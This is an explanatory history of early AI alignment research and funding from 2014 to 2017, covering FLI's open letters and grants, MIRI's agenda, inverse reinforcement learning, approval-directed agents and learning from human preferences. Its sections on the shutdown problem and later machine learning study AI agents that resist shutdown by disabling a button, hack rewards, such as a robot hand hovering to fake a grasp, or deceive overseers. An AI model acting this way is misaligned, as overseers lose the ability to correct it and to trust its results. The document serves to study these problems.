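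"Turning point" therefore fairly describes the change in the small institutes' relations with leading AI researchers, but exaggerates any change of opinion in the field. By Soares's count, fewer than five people had been working full time on alignment in the summer of 2014. With so few, one weekend with influential researchers could make a large difference to what they were able to do, even if most AI researchers went on as before.

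### The letter on autonomous weapons

FLI used the same method again in July 2015, with a much more specific demand. Its second open letter called for a worldwide ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Russell and Walsh presented it at IJCAI in Buenos Aires, while Richard Mallah of FLI collected signatures at a conference on AGI in Berlin. Conn reported that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the end of the year, including Hassabis, LeCun, Horvitz, Norvig, Etzioni and six past presidents of AAAI. More than 17,000 other people had also signed, including Hawking and Musk.

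This time the signers made a specific request, that governments prohibit a kind of weapon. FLI also counted the researchers separately, so the total is better evidence of what people in the field wanted. The result suggests that many AI researchers would support a real restriction on their technology, at least when the danger was easy to picture and few of them would lose work because of it. It doesn't show whether they would have accepted limits on research towards AGI, which several signers were paid to pursue.

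Economists and business leaders also adopted the open letter. After taking part in the conference, Brynjolfsson led one on the economic effects of AI that included specific policy proposals.

An open letter could not make governments act, however quickly it gathered signatures. On 28 September 2026, more than eleven years after the letter on weapons, the Future of Life Institute reported that ministers and UN officials meeting in New York had called on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement that November.

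## The research problems written down in 2014 and 2015

The open letter of January 2015 ended by stating that researchers could start on concrete problems at once. Nobody could say whether a superintelligence would be safe, because none existed to examine. Several people had therefore been looking for smaller questions, where it would be clear whether a computer scientist had solved them. They produced a list of research priorities that came with the letter, a mathematical agenda from MIRI, and proposals by Russell and by Christiano for machines that learn what people want.

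### Four questions about any AI system

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the priorities document, which the Future of Life Institute attached to the letter. Its short-term part opens with economics and law. The three wanted economists to forecast which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and lawyers to work out whether anyone could define an autonomous weapon precisely enough to ban it. The rest covers computer science under four headings. The long-term part uses the same headings for systems that might learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most mental tasks.

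| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did the designers build the system right? | Proving that the core of an operating system matches its specification | Proving that a system stays safe after rewriting itself many times |
| Validity | Did they build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again | A system that learns a human concept and misapplies it in a new situation |
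| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Programs that detect intruders and malware | A "container" for an AI system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control | If the system is wrong, can people fix it? | The handover between a self-driving car and its driver | A system that does not try to avoid being switched off |

The vacuum cleaner example, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, shows how the first two headings differ. A verification proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Suppose ψ is "collect 100 grams of dirt an hour". A robot with 10 grams in its container can meet this requirement by dumping and collecting the same dirt ten times an hour, so the proof can be correct while the floor gets no cleaner. The proof also guarantees nothing if φ is false, for example because a car is on a kind of road that its designers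 never considered. Mathematics cannot show that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

In these terms, Bostrom's "perverse instantiation" is a failure of validity, and a machine that resists its operators is a failure of control. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also warned that a very capable system trained this way might learn to manipulate the reward signal instead of doing the task.

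Listing these dangers beside vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars made them look like ordinary engineering problems. This was partly fair, because designers can make the same kind of mistake in both cases, but it played down Bostrom's fear that they would get no second attempt with a superintelligence. The long-term part also drew on the work of a small group, citing at least six of MIRI's technical reports.

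### MIRI's case for theory first

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the institute's own programme on 23 December, less than two weeks before the Puerto Rico conference. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying good goals, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably have made.

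Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing would be enough, and gave an example from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeatedly varying them and selecting the best, to produce an oscillator. One of the designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent system to find far stranger solutions.

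Soares and Fallenstein took Claude Shannon's work on chess as their model of good theory and wanted an equivalent for general intelligence. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers know from the description what a practical program should approximate.

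Researchers lacked, among other things, a theory of logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Under that assumption, someone with the complete plans of a complicated machine of ramps and levers would know which of two chutes a ball dropped into it will come out of. A real reasoner with the same plans may not have time to work it out. Soares and Fallenstein asked what probabilities it should assign in the meantime, because an advanced AI would face this difficulty whenever it predicted what a piece of software would do.

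Decision theory, the study of which choice is best, raised another problem. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. The usual causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed, so defecting is always better, earning 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. But the copy will make the same choice as the program, so if they follow this reasoning, both defect and get 1, when both could have cooperated and got 3. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that takes such logical connections into account, including cases where the other program is only similar.

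They named a further problem "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge. An AI that designs a more intelligent successor cannot predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be more intelligent. The AI therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The obvious argument for that trust is that the successor reasons the same way as the AI, and that the AI's own reasoning is sound. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that accepts only formal proof has difficulty approving a successor that uses the same system.

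The value learning problem is how a machine could acquire goals that nobody can write down in full. If programmers label scenes of happy people as good and scenes of suffering as bad, the simplest rule that fits the examples may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy. A machine following this rule might build smiling puppets. Soares and Fallenstein wanted systems that would notice what the examples left open and ask about it. The remaining topics were how an agent should model a world that includes itself and how to keep an agent open to correction, which they called corrigibility. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which uses the agenda's later title, lists a separate paper on each of the six topics.

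In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein assumed that advanced AI would be an agent with definite goals, probably one that improved itself or built its successor. They thought the theory would be useful whether such systems came in ten years or a hundred. They expected early superhuman systems to do much of the later safety research, so they chose problems that people could not safely hand over to those systems, such as how to stop a machine from deceiving the people who had given it the work. They conceded that the research might be irrelevant, but thought it wiser to take that risk than to leave all the theory to the last minute.

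A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The commenter thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. This objection has held up well, because the most capable systems of the following decade were large neural networks, whose makers did not write down a decision procedure that a better theory could replace. But Soares and Fallenstein had also warned that people might build powerful systems with methods they did not understand, and had thought it unlikely that anyone could align such systems. The success of neural networks makes this warning look more reasonable, though it also makes it harder to use the remedy they proposed, which was to develop the theory first.

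### Learning what people want from what they do

Russell wanted to change the goal of AI research. In an essay for Edge, he complained that researchers worked hard on maximising a given objective but treated the choice of objective as someone else's job. He argued that a machine that was very good at pursuing paperclips would still be making stupid decisions. He thought machines should learn what is desirable just as they learn how the world works.

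He suggested a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm is given a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In the inverse method, the algorithm infers from a person's behaviour the reward function that the person seems to be following. Russell had written about the idea in 1998 and in a 2000 paper with Ng, who later became a prominent sceptic about AI risk.

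Russell's example was a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot thinks an owner who prefers coffee makes it on 80% of mornings, and one who prefers tea makes coffee on 20%. At first, it considers the two preferences equally likely. After three mornings of coffee, the odds are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1, so the robot is about 98% sure that the owner prefers coffee. It learns that making coffee would help the owner, but does not start wanting coffee itself.

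In the same example, if the house has run out of tea, the owner will make coffee every morning whatever they prefer, and a robot that doesn't know the tea is gone will be just as confident that they prefer coffee. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and one that gives every outcome the same score fits anything a person could do. The robot therefore needs assumptions about how people turn their wishes into actions, and Russell admitted that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed.

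Russell was still optimistic, because books, films and direct observation provide an enormous record of what people do and what they think of it. He also expected companies to need machines that understood human preferences long before superintelligence, since nobody wants a household robot or a self-driving car without that understanding. He suggested that a machine should begin very uncertain about human values and be averse to risk, so that it would consult people before doing anything serious. His proposal assumed that machines could learn values much as they learn other facts, and that mistakes in ordinary products would teach designers what they needed to know.

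MIRI's researchers doubted that uncertainty would make a machine accept correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI whose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The AI is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It can learn which drug to use, but it has no reason to let the programmers replace the rule that led it to drugs. This is a good objection to relying on uncertainty if the machine is uncertain only within a framework its designers got wrong. The objection has less force if the machine also treats an attempt to stop it as evidence about what people want.

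### Acting on approval

Christiano questioned whether advanced AI needed goals of its own. In blog posts from the same period, he described an agent, Arthur, and its overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour. A goal-directed agent instead looks for the action that leads to the best outcome by its own standard.

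The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead rate an unnecessary detour 0.995, because it wastes only a little time, the detour's expected rating is just above 0.995, so Arthur takes it.

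Christiano thought this design would fail more gently. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will probably work carelessly, and Hugh will notice. An approval-directed agent would also help change its own design whenever Hugh approved, so its makers would not have to get everything right at the start.

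The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, which limits him to what Hugh can judge. Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and simple overseers and improving both together, using each generation of AI to help people oversee the next. He assumed that AI would advance gradually enough for this, and that its makers would use something like the machine learning of the day. He had no complete defence against bad actions that look good to Hugh, but he hoped to reduce the danger by having Hugh approve Arthur's internal reasoning as well.

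In a later post on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, Christiano said that thinking about such agents had made him more optimistic about AI control. He noted in the comments that Yudkowsky objected to his optimism about robustness. MIRI saw a small error in a machine's goals as potentially fatal, while Christiano expected to catch most errors along the way. The size of their disagreement depended largely on how quickly they expected AI to improve.

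### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility*, presented at an AAAI workshop in January 2015, narrowed the problem of control to an off switch. Davis had thought such a switch would be easy to provide. Soares and colleagues agreed that this was true for simple machines, but asked what happens when a machine can plan around the switch.

In the model used by Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Soares and colleagues wanted a scoring rule that would make the agent meet five requirements: shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent the press, not cause the press, build other machines only if they also obey the button, and otherwise do its normal job.

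A numerical example shows why this is hard. The agent's task is worth 10 points, and the operators will press the button with probability 0.4. The agent can disable the button or make sure that they press it, and either action loses it 1 point.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Get it pressed | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Disables it |
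| 20 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 20 − 1 = 19 | Gets it pressed |
| 10 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Leaves it alone |

The first row is a simple case of Bostrom's instrumental convergence. The second row may be worse, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

In this example, the agent leaves the button alone if shutdown is worth between 7.5 and about 11.7. The range is this wide only because the penalty for interfering is large. If the penalty were 0.1 instead of 1, the range would be from 9.75 to about 10.2. A fixed value for shutdown can therefore easily fall outside the safe range, particularly since the value of the task can change. For example, an agent that unexpectedly wins a lottery has much more to lose by stopping.

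Soares and colleagues therefore examined a rule that recalculates the compensation. It is a version of the technique in Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, where the starting point was an AI watched by someone with a finger on a detonator. Let U_N be the utility function for the normal task, U_S the one for shutting down, and a the agent's first action. The agent's overall utility U is then:

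U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if someone presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

E means expected value. The first part of f gives the agent what it would have expected to gain by carrying on, so it has no reason to prevent the press. The second part subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause the press. In the example, U_N is 10 and U_S is 0 if the agent leaves the button alone, so the compensation f is 10, as in the last row of the table.

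This agent obeys the button but has no incentive to keep it working. Suppose the button breaks, so that a press no longer stops the machine, and repairing it would reduce the value of the normal task from 10 to 9. Let U_S be 0 if the machine stops as it should and −1,000 if it does not. If the agent leaves the button broken, it gets 10 from the normal task when nobody presses the button. After a press, it gets −1,000 plus compensation of 1,010, which is also 10. If it repairs the button, it gets 9 in either case, so it leaves the button broken. A larger penalty would make no difference, because the compensation would grow by the same amount.

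Soares and colleagues proved that this holds for any loss, however small. In their example, an agent that writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button.

The rule has another flaw, because the agent plans as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, which is worth 10, and the compensation makes tails worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although doing so does not change how the coin lands. With more at stake, the same reasoning could lead an agent to take wild gambles and have itself shut down whenever they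 failed.

Soares and colleagues concluded that "a corrigible solution to the shutdown problem does not yet exist". The rule makes the agent shut down on command and otherwise do its normal job, but it does not reliably stop the agent from interfering with the button, and it gives the agent no reason to make the machines it builds obedient. They thought a better theory of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the neglected button, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also pointed out that nobody had defined shutdown for an agent halfway through constructing a building, when stopping its machines at once might endanger people nearby.

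*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later explanation of the paper, presents the results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility. They require no exotic assumptions about machines, but they apply to a real system only as far as it behaves like a maximiser. Soares and colleagues never meant to attach such a button to a real machine and expected the eventual solution to look nothing like their framework.

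Some philosophers have since tried to turn the second row of the table into a safety measure. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes building systems whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system learned to escape human control, it would press its own shutdown button, which would also alert its makers to what it could do. The paper argues that the risk of the system manipulating people into shutting it down is less serious than Soares and colleagues believed. This seems plausible if the system can reach its own button, but less so if it has to persuade somebody else to press it.

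### From the agendas to machine learning

Over the next two years, researchers applied parts of these proposals to ordinary learning systems. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which replaced the robot that only watches a person with a game that the two play together. Both score points according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask questions and pay attention.

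The same group applied the idea to an off switch. Suppose a robot's planned action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets the person decide, a person who knows whether the action is good will permit it if it is and stop it if it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working as long as it is unsure whether the action is good.

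This only partly answers MIRI's objection, because it works only while the robot is uncertain enough and the person is reliable enough. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good and thinks the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Acting is then worth 9.8 and waiting only 8.9, so the robot ignores the person. If its confidence comes from a mistake in its design, the switch won't protect people when they need it.

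*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also from 2016, did more to bring machine-learning researchers into the subject. Its six authors, who included Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Christiano, worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. Its owner may not have time to check every job. The robot might also experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket, or apply habits learned in an office to work on a factory floor.

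Several of these problems had appeared in the earlier documents. The camera trick resembles the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt, and the vase relates to a question in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda about how to make an agent have only a small impact on the world. The main change was that *Concrete Problems* described experiments a student could run on existing software and made little mention of superintelligence. MIRI moved in the same direction. Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for advanced machine learning, and MIRI acknowledged a fair amount of overlap between its two agendas and *Concrete Problems*.

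The most influential descendant was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watches pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and says which is better. A neural network learns to assign scores that explain these choices, and the robot then trains to get high scores. If clip A scores r₁ and clip B scores r₂, the model gives the probability that the person prefers A as:

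P(A preferred to B) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, though a reward function for that movement would be hard to write by hand.

The method combined parts of both earlier proposals. Like Russell's robot, the system inferred a reward function from evidence about people, but the evidence consisted of their judgements, as in Christiano's posts. Christiano had remarked that data on what people approve of were much scarcer than data on cause and effect, and collecting comparisons could produce more approval data. The 2017 system was less cautious than an approval-directed agent, because it maximised a learned score over a series of actions. In one experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and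 the camera, so that it only appeared to have grasped it.

People carried the ideas from one programme to the next. Christiano went to OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed extending the method to harder tasks, states that it builds on the priorities document, MIRI's work, *Concrete Problems* and Christiano's work. This shows that the later researchers knew the earlier writing and found its definitions useful, though they might have tried human feedback without it.

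By 2026, learning from human judgements is by far the most widely used of these lines of research, because AI companies train their chatbots with versions of it. Reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing the job, also remains a problem. METR found that the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. That is close to what Russell, Dewey and Tegmark warned about. The name "approval-directed agents" has largely fallen out of use, but researchers at Google DeepMind tested a closely related method, *MONA*, in 2025. They trained systems on an overseer's approval of each step instead of on later results, and found that this could prevent some reward hacking.

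Russell's cooperative games remain mostly academic. A Berkeley group used them in 2025 to train an assistant for building houses in the video game *Minecraft*, but the leading companies do not train their main models this way. MIRI's mathematical research has declined the most. The institute published an elegant partial answer to logical uncertainty in 2016, an algorithm far too slow to use, and in 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Interest in corrigibility has outlasted the agenda that introduced it. Theorists still propose solutions to the shutdown problem, and researchers can now study whether real AI systems, rather than imagined ones, will accept correction.

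### Where "alignment" came from

Yudkowsky and his colleagues had long called their goal "friendly AI". In November 2014 Russell, replying to Lanier, wrote about "the value alignment problem" and called for intelligence provably aligned with human values. According to the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, drafts of MIRI's agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November.

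A participant from MIRI recalled there that Russell had suggested the term to the institute earlier that year, before anyone used it publicly. Another participant later asked Russell at an event, and he said he had not coined it. Both statements can be true, since he may have heard the phrase elsewhere and passed it on. In the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a contributor called davidad found a paper on "value alignment" that Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had presented to AAAI in 2002. Few people had cited it, and nobody in either discussion knew whether Russell had read it.

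This evidence suggests that the phrase was at least twelve years old, that Russell probably brought it to MIRI, and that MIRI made it the name of a field. The evidence for Russell's role is one person's recollection, though the dates of the drafts fit it. MIRI dropped the word "value" so that people would not mistake value learning for the whole problem. Alignment in this sense includes building an agent that leaves its off switch alone, even if the agent has learned nothing about human values.

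The meaning of "aligned" also shifted. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* defined alignment only as getting agents to behave as the user intends. A system that faithfully helped a criminal would be aligned only under the second definition.

According to davidad, Yudkowsky adopted the new term in 2015 and Christiano used it in 2016, although Christiano still preferred "AI control" for the narrower problem of keeping a system from competently pursuing the wrong thing. The term became common after 2018, when a newsletter and an online forum for researchers were named after it. Russell switched to "provably beneficial AI", and in the subtitle of his 2019 book he called the subject "the problem of control".

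## The grants of 2015 and what they paid for

In January 2015, Musk promised the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million, a large sum for the subject. MIRI had raised about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a budget of about $1 million for 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, soon added its own money. It was then still a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which published many of its early reports.

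Musk explained his gift by pointing to the open letter. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* repeats his statement: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The letter may have persuaded him that respected researchers would take his money, but it can hardly have convinced him of the danger, because he had been warning about AI since the previous summer.

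### From 300 applications to 37 awards

FLI ran the first round as a competition for $6 million. It invited proposals for research projects and for centres that would study policy and forecasting, and published the research priorities document as a guide. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes an awkward condition on Musk's donation, which required FLI to spend it at $2 million a year for three years.

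FLI could spend the whole $6 million only if every project lasted three years. If it had spent $1.7 million in the first year on three-year projects and $300,000 on one-year projects, $300,000 would have gone unspent in each of the next two years, for a total of $600,000.

Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million by 30 March. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals by 17 May. A panel made the final choices in late June, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and FLI awarded between 6% and 7% of the money requested.

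The number of applications shows that many researchers were willing to work on the subject if someone paid them, but it is weaker evidence of how many had good ideas. FLI gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of the reviewers. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and thought them strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

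Some good applicants may also have dropped out. FLI told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and it limited universities' overhead charges to 15% of a grant. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because the money hardly justified writing a long proposal. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why the winning projects included relatively little deep learning. That shortage looks more serious in hindsight, because deep learning produced the powerful systems of the following decade.

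### What the winners planned to do

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every award. These are some of the larger or more consequential ones.

| Recipient | Award | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A joint Oxford–Cambridge centre for research on AI policy | Policy |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Machines that learn what people value | Long-term safety |
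| Francesca Rossi, Padua | $275,000 | Safety limits and ethical principles in collective decisions | Near-term reliability |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160 | Detecting when an AI system is failing | Near-term reliability |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | MIRI's research agenda | Long-term safety |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Inferring what people want when they act irrationally | Long-term safety |
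| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | Acting cautiously in situations the designers did not foresee | Near-term reliability |
| Heather Roff, Denver | $136,918 | Human control of autonomous weapons | Policy |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Systems that do what a human overseer would have done | Long-term safety |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | $49,310 | Forecasting the progress of AI | Policy |

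The 37 awards in the report add up to $6.70 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced about $7 million at the time, and its current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

Judging by their titles and summaries, nine awards worth $1.27 million paid for technical work on very capable future systems. Fifteen, worth $2.56 million, were for making AI more reliable, secure or ethical in the nearer term. Eleven, worth $2.67 million, supported work on policy, economics and strategy, and the last two, worth $0.20 million, paid for training in reasoning. These totals are approximate because several projects could fit more than one category.

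Technical work on superintelligence therefore received less than a fifth of the money. The share rises to about 45% if it includes Bostrom's centre and three of the smaller strategy projects, which also dealt mainly with superintelligence or human-level AI. Musk's donation supported work on MIRI's concerns alongside other AI research.

The panel also funded approaches that contradicted one another, which made sense when so little was known about which would work. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to build software for the kind of self-referential proof that MIRI studied. Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, received $196,650 after arguing that such proofs rest on unrealistic assumptions and run into paradoxes. He proposed to let a machine change itself in small, reversible steps and to test each change against experience.

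Russell's award had the clearest result. In his proposal, in the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, he promised "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning", and he and his colleagues published one the following year. The much smaller award to AI Impacts, with a further $8,700 from FHI, paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, as Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts*.

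Dewey, who now ran the grants programme, explained to *Fortune* how the research differed from what companies were already doing. He compared AI research to work at a nuclear power plant, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and another makes sure that it does not blow up (Vanian 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*). The comparison suits Bostrom's concerns better than some of the projects. For example, a system that recognises when it is failing is safer, but it is also a better product, so a company might have paid for it anyway.

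### Why Open Philanthropy joined in

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had known the argument about AI risk since 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that people from the community that later became effective altruism introduced him to Yudkowsky's views. He found the subject fascinating, but in 2012 he still publicly doubted that MIRI's work could achieve much.

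When Open Philanthropy began to study global catastrophic risks, it put AI on its list because the stakes might be very high and few donors seemed to be paying attention. Its staff already knew the arguments for concern but wanted to find out why most computer scientists had not engaged with them. In early 2014 they interviewed Russell, Dietterich and Tom Mitchell, who had served on the 2009 panel. They then paused the investigation until they could attend the Puerto Rico conference.

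The conference and the letter convinced GiveWell's staff that AI risk was worth funding. In March 2015 GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* called the conference "a major update" and AI risk "highly important and worthy of investment". The staff still ranked biosecurity higher, partly because it offered enough work for a full-time specialist. They also wondered whether Musk had just given the field all the money it could use.

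Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in a report on the cause. It considered Bostrom's argument about badly chosen goals highly speculative, but plausible enough to take seriously. It had looked for a sophisticated argument that the risk was not worth preparing for, and had found the published objections largely unconvincing. It also thought the misuse of AI by governments might be just as important. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that AI's potential to upset the balance between nuclear powers might be one of the most serious and least studied dangers.

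One of the report's arguments drew on the open letter, though Open Philanthropy did not know whether the signers had meant to endorse research on the loss of control. If they had, their expertise was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, which was also a reason to prepare. This argument deserves suspicion because it reaches the same conclusion from opposite facts. The experts' failure to examine the danger would be a fair reason to pay someone to investigate it, but not evidence that it is real.

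The report was more careful about timing. It accepted that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that early research might prove redundant if others did the most important work later, when they could see the problem more clearly. But it also argued that a field takes years to build and that research on problems such as surveillance and autonomous weapons would be useful sooner. These points supported starting modestly, as Open Philanthropy did.

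Open Philanthropy chose to add to FLI's competition, which it saw as the first attempt to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Amodei joined the review panel, and Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy helped with the logistics. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After the panel met in June, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed in the strongest group. *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, published by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records the award in August.

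The extra money also eased the problem with Musk's condition, because Open Philanthropy's contribution could fund shorter projects. Lempel persuaded other applicants to spread one or two years of funding over three. His colleagues later estimated that about ten projects would have lost something without this work on their budgets.

In September GiveWell admitted in its next *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) that its staff had spent too long on the grant, which had taken time from their search for a biosecurity specialist. But it raised the priority of AI risk, because interest in the subject was growing quickly and the field might need a full-time specialist after all, a job that Dewey later took.

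### What the 2017 review found

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed what the money had achieved after a year and a half. Open Philanthropy had expected that being a potential donor would give it some influence over the selection, and it did. In the first round, Amodei argued for eleven proposals that otherwise seemed likely to fail. Ten went forward, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy concluded that his presence had probably helped, but was not sure how much.

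Its verdicts on the projects were mixed.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 others | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened otherwise |
| 6 on policy and strategy | Probably not projects it would have funded, and some might have happened anyway |
| 8 by people or groups in effective altruism | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
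| 2 on training in reasoning | Likely to be valuable |

If no project appears in two rows, the remaining eight received no verdict. Open Philanthropy was enthusiastic about thirteen of the technical and field-building projects, roughly a third of the total. That is a respectable result for a first attempt in a field where nobody knew what would work, but it means much of the money went to projects that were less impressive or might not have needed it.

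In its review, Open Philanthropy also tried to isolate what its own $1,186,000 had paid for. About eight projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. Without the extra money, FLI might have rejected them or reduced everyone's grants to keep some of them. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Because Musk's money would have paid for a competition in any case, Open Philanthropy thought its grant had probably had only a small effect on the field as a whole. Lempel believed the results justified the money, but he was less sure they justified the time he had spent.

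By then, according to FLI, the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures measure the researchers' activity, but not whether any AI system became safer or how many of the papers would have been written without the grants. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some applicants might describe their existing research as AI safety to win a grant and then carry on as before.

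Open Philanthropy was also surprised by how little the projects cost. A typical one cost about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Winners had to renew their funding every year, which made it harder to hire people and get university approval for their plans, so the review recommended real multi-year grants. Open Philanthropy had already decided in 2015 to ask researchers in the field to check the instructions for any future competition before applicants saw them.

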